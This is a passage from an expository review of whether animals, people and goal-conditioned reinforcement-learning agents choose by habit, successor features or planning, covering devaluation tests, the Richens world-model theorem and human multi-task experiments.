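Reversing the transitions also helps with agents that do predict outcomes but do not plan. One such agent uses a successor representation, the original form of the successor features in the previous section. For each state *s*, it stores a number M(s, s̃) for every state *s̃*. This number is the expected count of future visits to *s̃*, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

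V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) r(s̃)

where r(s̃) is the reward in state *s̃* and the sum runs over all states. As with successor features, a change of reward leaves the stored predictions as they are, so the agent immediately has the correct value for its current policy.

A planner reaches its values differently, by following one transition at a time. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, *Reward Bases* gives the matrix of stored visits as

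M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where *I* is the identity matrix, which counts the present state as a visit. Each entry in M adds together every path between two states. Carvalho and colleagues describe M as a compilation of the transitions that discards information about each individual one. If a single transition changes, the agent can't look up which entries depended on it. It has to relearn them.

This gives an experimenter a way to separate the two agents. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that does so in three phases:

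1. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Suppose that N1 → N2 → N3 pays 10 and S1 → S2 → S3 pays 1.
2. They then see only the later part of each sequence, beginning with N2 or S2. In one condition the two rewards have changed places. In the other the third pictures have changed places, so that N2 leads to S3 and S2 leads to N3, and each third picture keeps its old reward.
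3. They choose between the two starting pictures, N1 and S1.

In both conditions the correct choice changes from N1 to S1. A planner gets both right by linking what it learned in the two phases. A model-free learner gets both wrong, because it stored the values of N1 and S1 in the first phase and has not seen either picture since. An agent with a successor representation is right only when the rewards change, because it still predicts that N1 will lead to N3, which is no longer true when the transitions change.

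In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments with people and found the kind of difference between conditions that a successor representation predicts. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* summarizes the result as a difficulty in revaluing transitions or policies. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that successor representations introduce "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Such a habit adjusts immediately when the value of outcomes changes, but slowly when what leads to them changes.

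The difference between the conditions does not rule out planning. A planner that learns new rewards faster than new transitions would also do worse when the transitions change. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. People may also use a mixture of the two methods.

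Setting A's weight to zero or replacing one target state with another changes only rewards. An agent with accurate successor features can therefore pass any simple devaluation test, as in the lever box. After the levers swap outcomes, its stored forecast for the left lever is still 0.9 of A and none of B, so it keeps pressing left when A is the goal. Changing the goal can show that the agent takes an outcome's current value into account, but showing that it predicts outcomes step by step also requires changing the transitions.

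### When a policy contains a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the strongest argument for the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent that succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was built or trained. Their argument challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

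The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal specifies a set of states or actions and whether the agent should reach it now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*. The agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

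The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 concerns an agent that meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth *n*. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

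|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an agent that always does as well as the best possible agent and a transition with P = 0.5, the error in estimating P is at most 0.5 at goal depth 3, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. At depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. Weaker agents' behavior also reveals transition probabilities if the agents can handle long enough goals. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501.

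The proof works by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose the left lever in the box is unreliable and opens the tray with A on only 30% of presses. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can recover it as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold *k*.
2. The agent receives a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press left now and then open the tray *at most k* times in ten attempts with the left lever, or press right now and then open it *more than k* times in ten attempts with the left lever.
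3. The experimenter looks only at the first press, which shows which way the agent has chosen.
4. The experimenter raises *k* until the agent changes from right to left, and estimates the probability as (k − ½)/10.

The chance of opening the tray at most twice in ten attempts is 38%, so the best agent presses right when *k* is 2. The chance of opening it at most three times is 65%, so the agent presses left when *k* is 3, and the estimate is 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent first presses left when *k* is 30, and the estimate is 0.295. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so ten attempts require a depth of 21 and 100 attempts require a depth of 201.

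Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average error fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600 for agents with the least training, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked well on average.

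The agents in the experiment were model-based. Each learned the transition probabilities explicitly and planned with them. The procedure recovered these probabilities from the agents' choices, without access to their models, which is good evidence that it works on an agent that has a model. The experiment does not show that model-free training produces a world model, and it leaves open how well the procedure would work on a network trained only on rewards.

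Theorem 1 is also compatible with the lookup table, because it applies to any policy that meets the standard, however the agent produces its choices. A table with the right entries would therefore contain the information in a world model, even though an agent using it would only ever look up one entry at a time. The table need not be huge. At depth 51, the procedure tries 25 thresholds for each transition, and an environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so a table of 50,000 first actions would be enough for the procedure to recover them all.

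A lookup table is implausible for a general agent because of the range of goals the agent can pursue. In the 20-state environment, a single step of a goal can specify any set of the 100 combinations of state and action, and there are about 10³⁰ such sets, too many for any agent to practise each one. An agent that succeeded at goals drawn at random from this range would almost certainly be working out what to do from something more compact than a table. But this argument requires success across a wide range of goals, which a devaluation test with two or three goals doesn't show.

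*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, so the results also cover agents that choose partly at random and environments that the agent sees only in part. Allowing randomness means that the failure rate must now be below one half. In the lever example, an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets wins half the time whatever the true probability is, so a success rate of one half gives no information about that probability. For an agent with no failures and P = 0.5, the new limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

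Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be able to achieve. The full set grows doubly exponentially with depth, but a much smaller set, made of goals with only two alternatives, is enough to recover the transitions. This strengthens the theorem by extending it to less capable agents, but also makes it less useful against the lookup-table explanation, because a smaller set of goals is easier to cover in training.

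### One-step goals and the lever test

Richens and colleagues also prove a result about agents that pursue only one-step goals, which must come true directly after the agent's first action (Theorem 2). Even if such an agent had a perfect policy for all one-step goals, an observer who saw every choice it made could not rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any set of choices is consistent with perfect behaviour, whatever the probabilities are. For example, suppose an agent presses the left lever when its goal is A and the right lever when its goal is B. The left lever may always produce A, or it may produce A only slightly more often than the right lever does. Both levers may also produce A half the time and B half the time. The agent's choices show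 only that left is at least as good as right for getting A.

This is weaker than a world model, but if we already know that each lever reliably brings a different outcome, it shows that the agent's choices match which lever brings which outcome. The theorem doesn't show how they came to match, and the two-row table would produce the same choices.

Whether Theorem 2 applies to a lever test depends on when the outcome arrives. If a press delivers food at once, "get A" and "get B" are one-step goals and the theorem applies. In the box from the previous section, the agent first opens a tray and takes the outcome on the next step, so the theorem does not apply. Theorem 1 does not help much either. "Open the tray, then take A" has a depth of 2. At that depth, the theorem's limit on the error for P = 0.5 is 0.71, which is larger than any possible error. Theorem 1 also requires the agent to succeed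 at many other goals of the same depth, which a devaluation test never gives it.

Levers that never fail are an exception. When P is 0 or 1, the limit in Theorem 1 is zero, so the agent's choices can reveal the transition exactly. One attempt at a goal of depth 3 is enough. The goal is either to press left now and then find that the left lever *does not* open the tray with A, or to press right now and then find that it *does*. If the left lever always opens that tray, only the second option can succeed, so an agent with any chance of achieving the goal must press right.

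This goal tests something that devaluation does not, because the correct first press depends on what the left lever does, not on the worth of A. An experimenter could easily add such goals to a devaluation test, but they would have to be held out of training, since an agent trained on them could store the answers.

### Having a world model and using it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their result, which is that Theorem 1 proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. In their procedure, the experimenter queries the policy thousands of times, compares the answers and calculates the probabilities. The agent may have no way of doing the same with its own policy.

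The conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents means that a general agent must learn the information in a world model. It does not follow that the agent predicts outcomes at the time of choice, which is the sense of "model-based" that matters for devaluation. A network could spread this information across millions of stored responses and still choose by retrieving one of them. Researchers can look for planning more directly by examining what happens inside a network as it chooses.

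Theorem 1 assumes that transition probabilities never change, and it concerns an environment that the agent has already mastered. If the experimenter rewires the levers, a frozen table still encodes the old wiring, and the extraction procedure would recover a world model that is now wrong. The procedure would recover the new probabilities from a planner that had seen the new wiring.

Richens and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They compare Theorem 1 with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents able to adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what. Suppose one feature of the environment influences another at the same moment. An agent could pursue every goal perfectly by predicting how the two features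 usually change together, without knowing which causes the other. This gap would matter only if someone interfered with one of the features. Similarly, an agent could choose the right lever for every setting of the reward weights and still choose the wrong one after the levers swap outcomes.

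## Animals and people when only the current want changes

Hunger, thirst and satiety change what an animal wants without changing what its actions do. In this respect they work like a trained agent's goal input. In successor-feature terms, a rat's bodily state sets the reward weights *w*, and its knowledge of the lever box supplies the forecast ψ.

A network may already have trained on the goal used to test it, and tests on networks often leave this problem unresolved. Experiments on animals and people can help. For example, an experimenter can create a want in a rat for the first time on the day of the test, when the rat has no trained response to it.

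### Hunger as a cue

A bodily state also produces sensations, and an animal can learn to respond to these as it does to lights or tones. A rat that earns rewards for turning left when hungry and right when thirsty could store one response for each sensation. It would then choose correctly without considering where either path leads, like the agent with a two-row table.

Rats can learn to use the sensation of hunger or thirst as a signal for which route to take. In an experiment that the psychologist Clark Hull published in 1933, two routes led to the same goal box. One was open on days when the rats were hungry, and the other on days when they were thirsty. Knowing where a route went didn't help the rats choose, so they had to rely on the sensation, and they learned to do so only slowly. Robert Leeper (1935) put the food and the water in different places, and his rats learned much faster.

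The two-food experiment described at the start avoids this problem through outcome-specific satiety. A rat can't use general fullness to determine which of the two levers to avoid. A rat full of grain does have a distinctive sensation after an hour of tasting grain, but no earlier reward has linked that sensation to either lever.

Dickinson and Balleine gave a stronger answer with their work on incentive learning, in which an animal learns what a food is worth in a particular bodily state by eating it in that state. In an experiment published in 1992, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then let them eat until they were no longer hungry and ran an extinction test. Rats that had never eaten the training food when full pressed about as much as rats that were still hungry. Rats that had previously eaten it when full, away from the lever, pressed less. Likewise, rats that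 were trained when full pressed more after becoming hungry only if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

Both groups were full when they faced the lever, so if fullness were simply a cue that weakened pressing, it would have affected both. The earlier meals could not have trained a response to the lever, because there was no lever to press. The meals changed how much the rats valued the food, which could affect pressing only if the rats knew that pressing earned the food. In the usual satiety procedure, the hour of free feeding both fills the rat and lets it learn that grain has become less appealing.

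Incentive learning also limits the comparison with a goal input, because a rat learns separately how its bodily state affects the worth of a food and which action brings that food. A UVFA can learn a single mapping from goal input to action values from the rewards it earns under each goal, without separately estimating what the outcome is worth.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, suggest that feeding an animal before the test may also act as a change of context, which by itself moves the animal from habit back to goal-directed control. They cite an experiment in which mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets out of habit in one context and in a goal-directed way in another. A rat that passes the test after a large meal may therefore have been pressing out of habit until then. It would still be using the food's present value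 during the test, but passing would be weak evidence of how it chose during training.

### Wants that are new at test

The psychologist Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929 that rats can learn a maze before they have any reason to get through it. He ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end from the first day, while others found none for several days. The second group made many more errors at first, but their errors fell sharply on the day after they first found food. Blodgett called this latent learning, because the rats had learned something about the maze that did not show in their behaviour until there was food to reach.

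Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it from the eleventh day onward. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, the third group made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

An ordinary Q-learner could not improve this quickly. Its first rewarded run would raise the value of only the final choice, and the reward would take about 14 runs to affect the first choice. A learner that remembers its recent choices and credits all of them with the reward would be faster. But it would gain just as much from its first reward with no earlier experience of the maze, and the rats that found food from the start took many days to reach the same standard. The third group must therefore have learned something useful during the ten runs without food.

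The rats need not have learned a model for planning. An agent that stored a successor representation while wandering the maze could also return to the food right after first finding it, since it would already know which turns tend to lead to the goal box. The rats' bodily state did not change, because they were hungry throughout. The goal box became worth reaching after they found food in it once, so the experiment resembles giving an agent a target state that nobody has set as its goal before.

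In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested how rats respond to a cue for salt when their bodies need it for the first time. They trained the rats with one lever that appeared just before a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth and another that appeared before a squirt of sugar water. The rats disliked the salt and learned to turn away from its lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of sodium. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

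A trained response cannot explain this change. The rats had always avoided the salt lever and had never been short of sodium, so no reward could have taught them to approach the lever in that state. They must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with a value that the taste of salt had never had for them before.

However, the lever in this experiment only signalled salt, which came whatever the rats did. The result therefore meets something like Dickinson's desire criterion but doesn't test his belief criterion, which concerns the effects of an animal's own actions. Krieckhaus and Wolf had come closer to testing that in 1968. They trained thirsty rats to press for salty water, then made them short of sodium and withheld the drink. These rats pressed more than rats that had worked for drinks without sodium. Later experiments by Dickinson suggested that this effect did not depend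 on which action had earned the sodium. The place where the rats had tasted salt seemed to stimulate responding in general.

Salt also differs from ordinary food because the rats found it attractive without having eaten it while deprived. The appetite for sodium appears to be largely innate, much as the designer of a successor-feature agent builds in the multiplication by *w*. By contrast, a rat has to learn what a food pellet is worth in a new state.

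### Telling people that an outcome is worthless

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for a person just by saying so, which makes the procedure closer to changing a goal input than feeding a rat is. The task they use most often for this is the slips-of-action task, according to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In its usual form, it has these stages:

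1. The participant sees a closed box with a picture of a fruit on the front and presses a left or right key. The correct key opens the box, and the participant gets a different fruit from inside and some points. Over many trials, the participant learns the correct key for each of six boxes.
2. The experimenter then shows the fruits from inside the boxes, with crosses through two of them. These fruits no longer earn points, and collecting them costs points.
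3. The closed boxes appear one after another in quick succession. The participant should press for boxes that contain valuable fruit and do nothing for the others. No feedback follows a press.

Pressing for a box that contains a crossed-out fruit is a slip of action. A high number of slips suggests that the picture on the front of the box triggers the response regardless of what is inside.

One criticism is that participants can turn the instruction into a rule before the boxes appear. Someone who remembers that the apple box contains a pineapple, and sees a cross through the pineapple, can decide not to press when the apple box appears. This rule requires knowing what the box contains, but not what the left or right key does, so a person can pass without using any link between action and outcome.

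Another criticism is that the task measures the ability to stop oneself from pressing. An impulsive person could know that the pineapple is worthless and still press too quickly. People must also remember which fruits have crosses, so a poor memory would produce slips too.

Researchers have answered the second criticism with a control task that puts the crosses on the pictures on the front of the boxes. Participants still have to remember two crossed-out items and withhold their presses, but they no longer need to think about the contents. If they make many more slips when the crosses are on the fruits inside, poor inhibition alone is an unlikely explanation. In a different test, participants see two open boxes with different fruits, one of them now worthless, and have to press the key that earned the other. There is always a key to press, so inhibition matters much less, and participants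 must know which key earned which fruit.

*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* makes some outcomes worthless from the start of training. Participants learn to press for valuable outcomes and not to press for worthless ones. At test, some outcomes of each kind change value. A person whose only difficulty is holding back a press should easily start pressing for an outcome that has become valuable. Participants did worse after changes in both directions, which is hard to explain as a failure of inhibition.

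In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) looked for a connection between instructed devaluation and planning. They recruited 90 people online to play two versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. Gold and silver coins went into separate containers, and participants knew that once a container was full, further coins of that colour would earn nothing.

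After 200 trials, the experimenters stopped showing the results of choices and told each participant that the container for one colour of coin was full, which made those coins worthless. In the next 20 test trials, a participant who used the coins' present value should have stopped paying a cent to play for that colour. The experimenters also gave participants four seconds to collect coins freely from the screen, to check that they understood which coins had lost their value.

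People who stopped playing for the worthless coins also tended to show stronger signs of planning in the two-step task (p = .003). The sign of planning in that task is that the effect of a reward depends on whether the preceding transition was common or rare. In the statistical model, the strength of this pattern was 0.08 for a person with average sensitivity to devaluation, 0.18 for a person one standard deviation above average, and about zero for a person one standard deviation below. Sensitivity to devaluation had no detectable relationship with the tendency to repeat rewarded choices, a sign of simple model-free learning.

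But passing this devaluation test did not require planning. A gold or silver border on the screen indicated which coins were available, so participants could pass by following the rule "don't play when the border is gold." People who planned may have done better on the test simply because they paid more attention to the game. Gillan and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by adjusting for how many times each person had failed a quiz on the instructions. They also ran a second experiment with 95 new participants, who had to change their preference between two actions in a single game, and found the same relationship.

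Average results can also hide differences between people. Watson and colleagues describe a study with food rewards in which about a third of participants responded more for the food they still wanted, while the rest responded about equally for both. The average difference was still statistically significant, so a conventional analysis would have classed the whole group as goal-directed.

### Five attempts to produce habits by overtraining

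If devaluation tests on people measure the same thing as those on rats, long training should make people fail them. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that had shown this, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Its 31 participants trained for either one or three days, pressing keys for two snacks in response to pictures on a screen. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days responded more for the unwanted snack than those who had trained for one.

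De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining, using variants of four earlier procedures. Two experiments trained people to avoid something unpleasant, one used a slips-of-action task, and two were independent attempts to replicate Tricomi and colleagues' result. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments.

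The first experiment shows how the avoidance tasks worked. The experimenters attached electrodes to both wrists of 74 students. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing the left pedal within 750 milliseconds. A rectangle on the right worked the same way for the right wrist, and one in the middle meant no shock would come. One group practised with each signal twice, and the other group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student that no more shocks would come there, and presented each signal three more times without shocks. A student who kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist would have been acting out of habit.

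Small samples do not obviously explain the failures. If the effect were as large as in the earlier experiment, 16 people in total would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group, which gave about the same chance of detecting an effect roughly half as large. They acknowledge that the earlier task differed considerably from three of theirs, so it was a poor guide to how many participants they needed.

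It is less clear whether their long training was long enough. Practising a pedal press 33 times in one session is far less training than rats get when they work for the same food every day for weeks. The test itself may also have alerted people to the change. Watson and colleagues point out that goal-directed control may quickly take over when a subject notices that the situation has changed, and students who had just watched an experimenter disconnect the electrodes almost certainly noticed.

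People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do worse on devaluation tests, and psychiatric researchers have taken this as evidence of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't affect performance on these tests, the patients' difficulty may lie in their goal-directed control instead. The same finding makes it harder to treat a healthy person's success as evidence that a habit could have formed but didn't.

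### Planners that ignore devaluation

An agent that chooses only by planning, with no habit component, can also keep working for a devalued outcome after overtraining. Garrett, Allen and Daw (2022) simulated such an agent in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*.

Their agent groups its experiences by the hidden situation, or "latent cause", that it infers produced them, and keeps what it learns about each situation separate. Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for pellets for weeks, then gets sick after eating pellets in another cage. It could conclude that pellets are bad everywhere, or only in the situation that applied in the other cage. In the second case, it returns to the lever, correctly predicts that pressing brings pellets, and values them as highly as before.

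In the two-lever box, outcome A was originally worth 1 and is now worthless, while B is worth 0.5. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the original situation still applying, it values the left lever at 0.9*p* and the right at 0.45, so it keeps pressing left as long as *p* is above one half. Long, uneventful training could plausibly raise *p* by giving the agent more reason to treat the lever box as a stable situation of its own.

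The simulated agents still refused the devalued food when the experimenters offered it directly, so the usual consumption check would not have revealed the problem. Garrett and colleagues do not claim that all apparent habits arise this way. But their result means that an animal that keeps responding after devaluation may still be predicting outcomes, even if it passes the consumption check.

Changing a goal input removes one source of this ambiguity. The agent has the new goal weights when it chooses, so it does not have to apply in one place what it learned in another. But an agent that infers its situation from many signals could still rely too little on the goal input and keep pursuing the devalued outcome, even though it plans.

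### People with new reward weights

In the human experiments so far, some outcomes changed value and the others stayed the same. A more demanding test gives people a complete set of new reward weights, and nobody can practise every set because there are infinitely many. DeepMind (2020) presented successor features as a middle ground between model-free agents, which cannot learn a route for every set of preferences, and planners, which can adapt to any preferences but must simulate every route.

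The version of this idea that psychologists have tested combines successor features with *generalized policy improvement*, the formal name for reusing stored policies in the way that Barreto and colleagues proposed. If the agent has stored successor features ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on for several old policies, it calculates

Q(s, a) = max over *i* of [ψᵢ(s, a) · w]

and takes the action with the highest value. The new weights affect every value, but the agent only considers futures that one of its old policies would have produced.

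Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, had people make two steps of choices through a branching set of states. Each final state contained different amounts of several resources. At the start of every trial, participants saw what each resource was worth, so the same final state could bring a large reward on one trial and a loss on another. After training with several sets of values, they received a new set that would lead different learning methods to different final states.

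Tomov and colleagues ran three exploratory experiments and then a large one with a preregistered analysis. The models they compared included a UVFA, a planner and a standard model-free learner. Participants who learned the task behaved as if they were reusing old policies. This result doesn't describe people who found the task too hard to learn.

In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants played a simpler game in a brain scanner, collecting gems from four cities and selling them. Each city had a fixed number of each of three kinds of gem, and each trial began with a list of prices between −2 and 2 dollars per gem. The profit from a city was the number of each kind of gem multiplied by its price, summed over the three kinds. The participants knew this formula but had to discover how many gems of each kind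 each city had.

The experiment had six blocks of 68 trials. In the first 32 trials of a block, participants saw the gems and profit after each choice. The prices came from four training lists: (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Suppose that in one block Sydney had (120, 50, 110) gems, Tokyo (60, 200, 20), New York (90, 80, 190) and London (140, 150, 40). Sydney would be the best city for two of the training lists and Tokyo for the other two, so New York and London would never be the best choice for a training list.

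The rest of the block mixed 16 more training trials with 20 test trials, which used four new price lists and gave no feedback. A test trial was therefore an extinction test with held-out reward weights. The new lists made New York or London the best city, but only just:

| New prices | Sydney | Tokyo | New York | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −100 | −90 | **90** |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 160 | **180** | 50 |
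| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | −120 | **200** | 30 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | 240 | −20 | **250** |

A planner who remembered every city's gems would choose the cities in bold. An agent that reused only the two policies that were best in training, "go to Sydney" and "go to Tokyo", would choose whichever of the two made more profit. This prediction depends on limiting which policies the agent considers, because generalized policy improvement would make the same choices as the planner if it evaluated all four cities.

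Participants made the best choice on 82.9% of training trials. On test trials, they went to Sydney or Tokyo 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, and on 92.9% of those trials they picked the more profitable of the two. The new prices strongly affected which old choice they made, so they were not just repeating old choices out of habit. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial, compared with 77 for random choice, 165 for perfect reuse and 180 for perfect planning.

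The four accounts fit these choices to different degrees:

| Account | Prediction for the new prices | Fit to people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| UVFA | Old cities on the three lists that resemble training lists; Tokyo and London about equally attractive for (1, 1, −1) | Close on all four lists |
| Reuse of the two best training policies | Sydney, Tokyo, Sydney, Tokyo | The most common choice on three lists; about half the choices on the fourth |
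| Planning with a complete model | London, New York, New York, London | Poor on three lists; about half the choices on the fourth |
| Model-free learning | No values for new prices; at best, repeats old choices regardless of price | Poor, because people picked the better old city |

Hall-McMaster and colleagues favour reuse, but half their participants departed from its predictions on one list, (1, 1, −1), which least resembled the training lists. On that list, people split evenly between Tokyo, the better old city, and London, the best city overall. Hall-McMaster and colleagues therefore accept that a UVFA could explain the behaviour, and note that a minority of participants in Tomov and colleagues' study also behaved like a UVFA.

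A UVFA would have trouble with this list because the third gem had a price of 0 throughout training, so an estimator could fit all the training profits perfectly while giving that gem no weight. For (2, −1, −1), this estimator would value Sydney at 190 and London at 130, and so choose Sydney. It would also choose the better old city for the next two lists. For (1, 1, −1), it would value London at 290 and Tokyo at 260, which makes a mixture of the two choices quite likely. Its choices would therefore look much like people's, even though it would have no stored policies to reuse.

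The brain scans offered some evidence against a UVFA. Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize from brain activity which city a participant was seeing, then applied it to the test trials. In visual areas, the classifier gave the better old city an average probability of 28.1%, compared with 25% by chance, and gave the best city overall about four percentage points less. A basic UVFA calculates a value for every available action, which gives no reason to expect more activity for the old cities than for the others. People whose visual areas showed more activity for the better old city also chose it more often.

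However, the scans did not reveal outcome prediction. If people were using successor features, their brain activity might be expected to encode the number of gems in the cities they were considering, but the researchers could not detect these numbers in any of the four regions they examined. They suggest that their method may have been too insensitive, or that people chose by noticing similarities between the new and old price lists and did not use the gem numbers.

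Participants may also have been planning with incomplete memories. After the scan, they estimated how many gems each city had contained in the last block. Those who remembered less about the two cities that had been poor choices in training were more likely to reuse their old choices. A planner would have done the same after forgetting what New York and London contained, or after judging that 10 or 20 extra points weren't worth the effort of considering all four cities.

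The game could not separate these explanations because it ended after one choice. With only one step, successor features are the contents of each city, which is also all a planner's world model would need. In a game with several steps, a planner should be able to report what it would find at each stop along a familiar route, whereas an agent with successor features would have only the combined total. It would also help to use more price lists on which reuse and a UVFA predict different cities, since only one of the four in this experiment distinguished them.

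## Networks trained on many goals

An experimenter can keep a complete record of a network's training, which is impossible for everything a rat or a person did before an experiment. The experimenter can use this record to determine how far a test goal lies from the goals the network practised. At one extreme, the network has pursued the test goal thousands of times, and a stored response can explain any success. At the other, training included no goals, so the network has no stored response to a goal. Most of the studies along this range were about motivation, transfer between tasks or memory, and did not describe a change of goal as devaluation.

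### Goals from training

In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) gave a network a goal input that works much like hunger. Their agent moves around a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, which offer water, food, sleep and play. The network receives the agent's position and four reward weights, called motivations, one for each room. When the agent collects what a room offers, it earns a reward equal to that room's weight, and the weight drops to zero. The other three weights grow by 1 at every step until they reach a cap.

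The best strategy depends on the cap. If the agent steps back and forth between two rooms, each room's weight has recovered to 1 by the time the agent returns, so it earns 1 per step. If it instead circles through all four rooms, spending three steps in each, it returns to each room after nine steps away and earns 9, 0 and 1 there, an average of 3.33 per step. With a cap of 1, the same loop earns only 0.67 per step.

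Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with caps from 1 to 100. The networks learned to go back and forth when the cap was low and to circle the rooms in a loop when it was high. Another 41 networks received zeros in place of the weights, although their rewards still depended on the true weights. Only one of these learned the loop, and 13 collected less reward than an agent moving at random. Going back and forth is easy to learn because the reward comes on the next step. The reward for the loop comes only after a long trip, and without the weights the network has no information about how much reward a room will give when the agent returns.

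These results show that the weights helped the networks learn. They are weaker evidence that a trained network would abandon a room that had lost its value. As Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, the other inputs were enough to find the best strategy, so a network that had learned the loop might keep following it whatever the weights were. An experimenter could test this by freezing the network, holding the weight for food at zero and seeing whether the agent starts to skip the food room.

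This test would only partly resemble the network's training. The agent cannot go two steps without collecting something, so some weight dropped to zero at least 200,000 times during the 400,000 training steps. But this was always the weight of the room the agent was in, and it soon began to grow again. A weight of zero for a distant room would be a new combination of inputs that had each occurred in training.

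Returning to one room repeatedly does not by itself show a habit. In a variant meant to resemble addiction, one "smoking" room had a cap of 10 and the others had a cap of 1. The agent spent most of its time near the smoking room and kept going back in. This was a good strategy because nothing else was ever worth more than 1. To distinguish it from a habit, an experimenter would again have to hold the weight at zero.

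A second task is closer to ordinary devaluation, because distant outcomes are often worthless in training. The agent travels between ten cities connected by roads. Its goal input marks three of them as targets, each worth 5, and the agent loses an amount proportional to the length of each journey. When the agent visits a target, the mark for that city drops to zero. After 100,000 training episodes, the network took the shortest route in 82 of 100 tests, and its routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest ones.

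There are only 120 ways to choose three cities out of ten. Unless the experimenters removed the test combinations from training, the agent had seen each one about 800 times. A table with one row for each combination of position and remaining targets would need 1,750 rows and would give the shortest route every time. An agent using this table would also stop heading for a city as soon as the city's mark disappeared. The result is therefore as consistent with stored responses as with planning.

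### Failing at a practised goal

A network trained on many goals can still fail to reach some of them, and its mistakes can look like habits. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained small UVFAs to reach any square of an 8 × 8 grid, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Twenty networks, which differed only in the randomness of their training, were then tested on every combination of start and goal. On average, they reached the goal within the allowed 16 steps in 44% of cases, with a range from 26% for the worst network to 67% for the best.

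The networks trained for only 500 episodes, about eight for each of the 64 goals, so their low average is weak evidence of what a well-trained UVFA can do. The way they failed is more informative. The program works out which square each move would lead to, and the network only rates that square for the current goal. The agents were therefore looking one step ahead with a perfect world model, and they failed because the network's values for the squares were wrong.

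At test, neither the grid nor the agent's choices involve chance, so for a given goal each square leads to exactly one next square. Dash could follow these steps from every square to see whether the agent would reach the goal, get stuck on another square, or cycle endlessly. The agent's moves from the squares next to the goal predicted its success well. If it would not step into the goal from any of them, it can never arrive. In the main experiment, Dash flagged every goal that the agent would enter from at most half of the neighbouring squares. Of the flagged goals, 92% had success rates below 25%, and they included 93% of all goals with rates that low.

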